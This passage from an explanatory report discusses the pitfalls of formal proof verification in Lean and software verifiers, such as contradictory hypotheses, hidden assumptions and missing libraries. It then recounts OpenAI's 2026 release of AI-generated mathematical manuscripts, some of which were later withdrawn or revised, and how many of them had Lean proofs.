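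Contradictory hypotheses are another risk. If a theorem assumes both "p is odd" and "p = 2", any conclusion follows. Ansari and Liza guard against this by first testing whether a step's premises can all be true together. Lean does not run this test automatically.

An unproved assumption can also affect results far from where it appears. Brugger and colleagues study this in software verification, where programmers often assume that some piece of code works and plan to prove it later. In their small example, a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the verifier confirms that the result is n(n + 1)/2. But one line is an assumption that i ≤ n, where i starts at 0. That assumption supports a condition on the program's loop, and that condition supports the final formula. When n = −2, the assumption is false and so is the formula, since the program returns 0 but n(n + 1)/2 is 1.

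In a large project, the connection may not be visible in the code. A procedure may rely on a list being sorted, and therefore on every other procedure that changes the list, even if it never calls them. Brugger and colleagues trace such connections by recording which facts the solver used in each proof and joining the records into one graph. An auditor can then see every assumption that a result depends on and ignore the rest. Lean has a simpler tool, a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, which shows whether any proof the theorem relies on contains "sorry". The list does not include the hypotheses in the theorem's own statement, so the reader has to check those separately.

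Many subjects also lack a formal library. Feng and colleagues took premises from ordinary text partly because a checker that relies on Mathlib can handle only mathematics. Even within mathematics, if nobody has formalised the basic objects of a field, the translator has to define them first, and every new definition may be wrong. P-FOLIO has the same difficulty on a small scale, since most of the untranslated steps needed words missing from the problem's formal vocabulary.

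### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, found by an early version of its model Astra. All ten came with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", according to Quartz (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Only some have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

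Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. The one sign error apparently led to all three withdrawals, which would mean it carried over from one manuscript to the others. The report doesn't say whether any of these manuscripts had a Lean proof.

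Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had asked AI companies to supply formal proofs whenever possible. The group did not endorse the results. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, but until then readers, human or model, must keep track of definitions and assumptions themselves for most of the main results.

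A Lean proof may not follow the manuscript it accompanies. In August, people and the model prepared the manuscripts first, and the model then formalised the arguments, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Such a proof can establish the theorem if the formal statement and definitions are right, but a step in the manuscript could still be wrong if the formal proof avoids that step.
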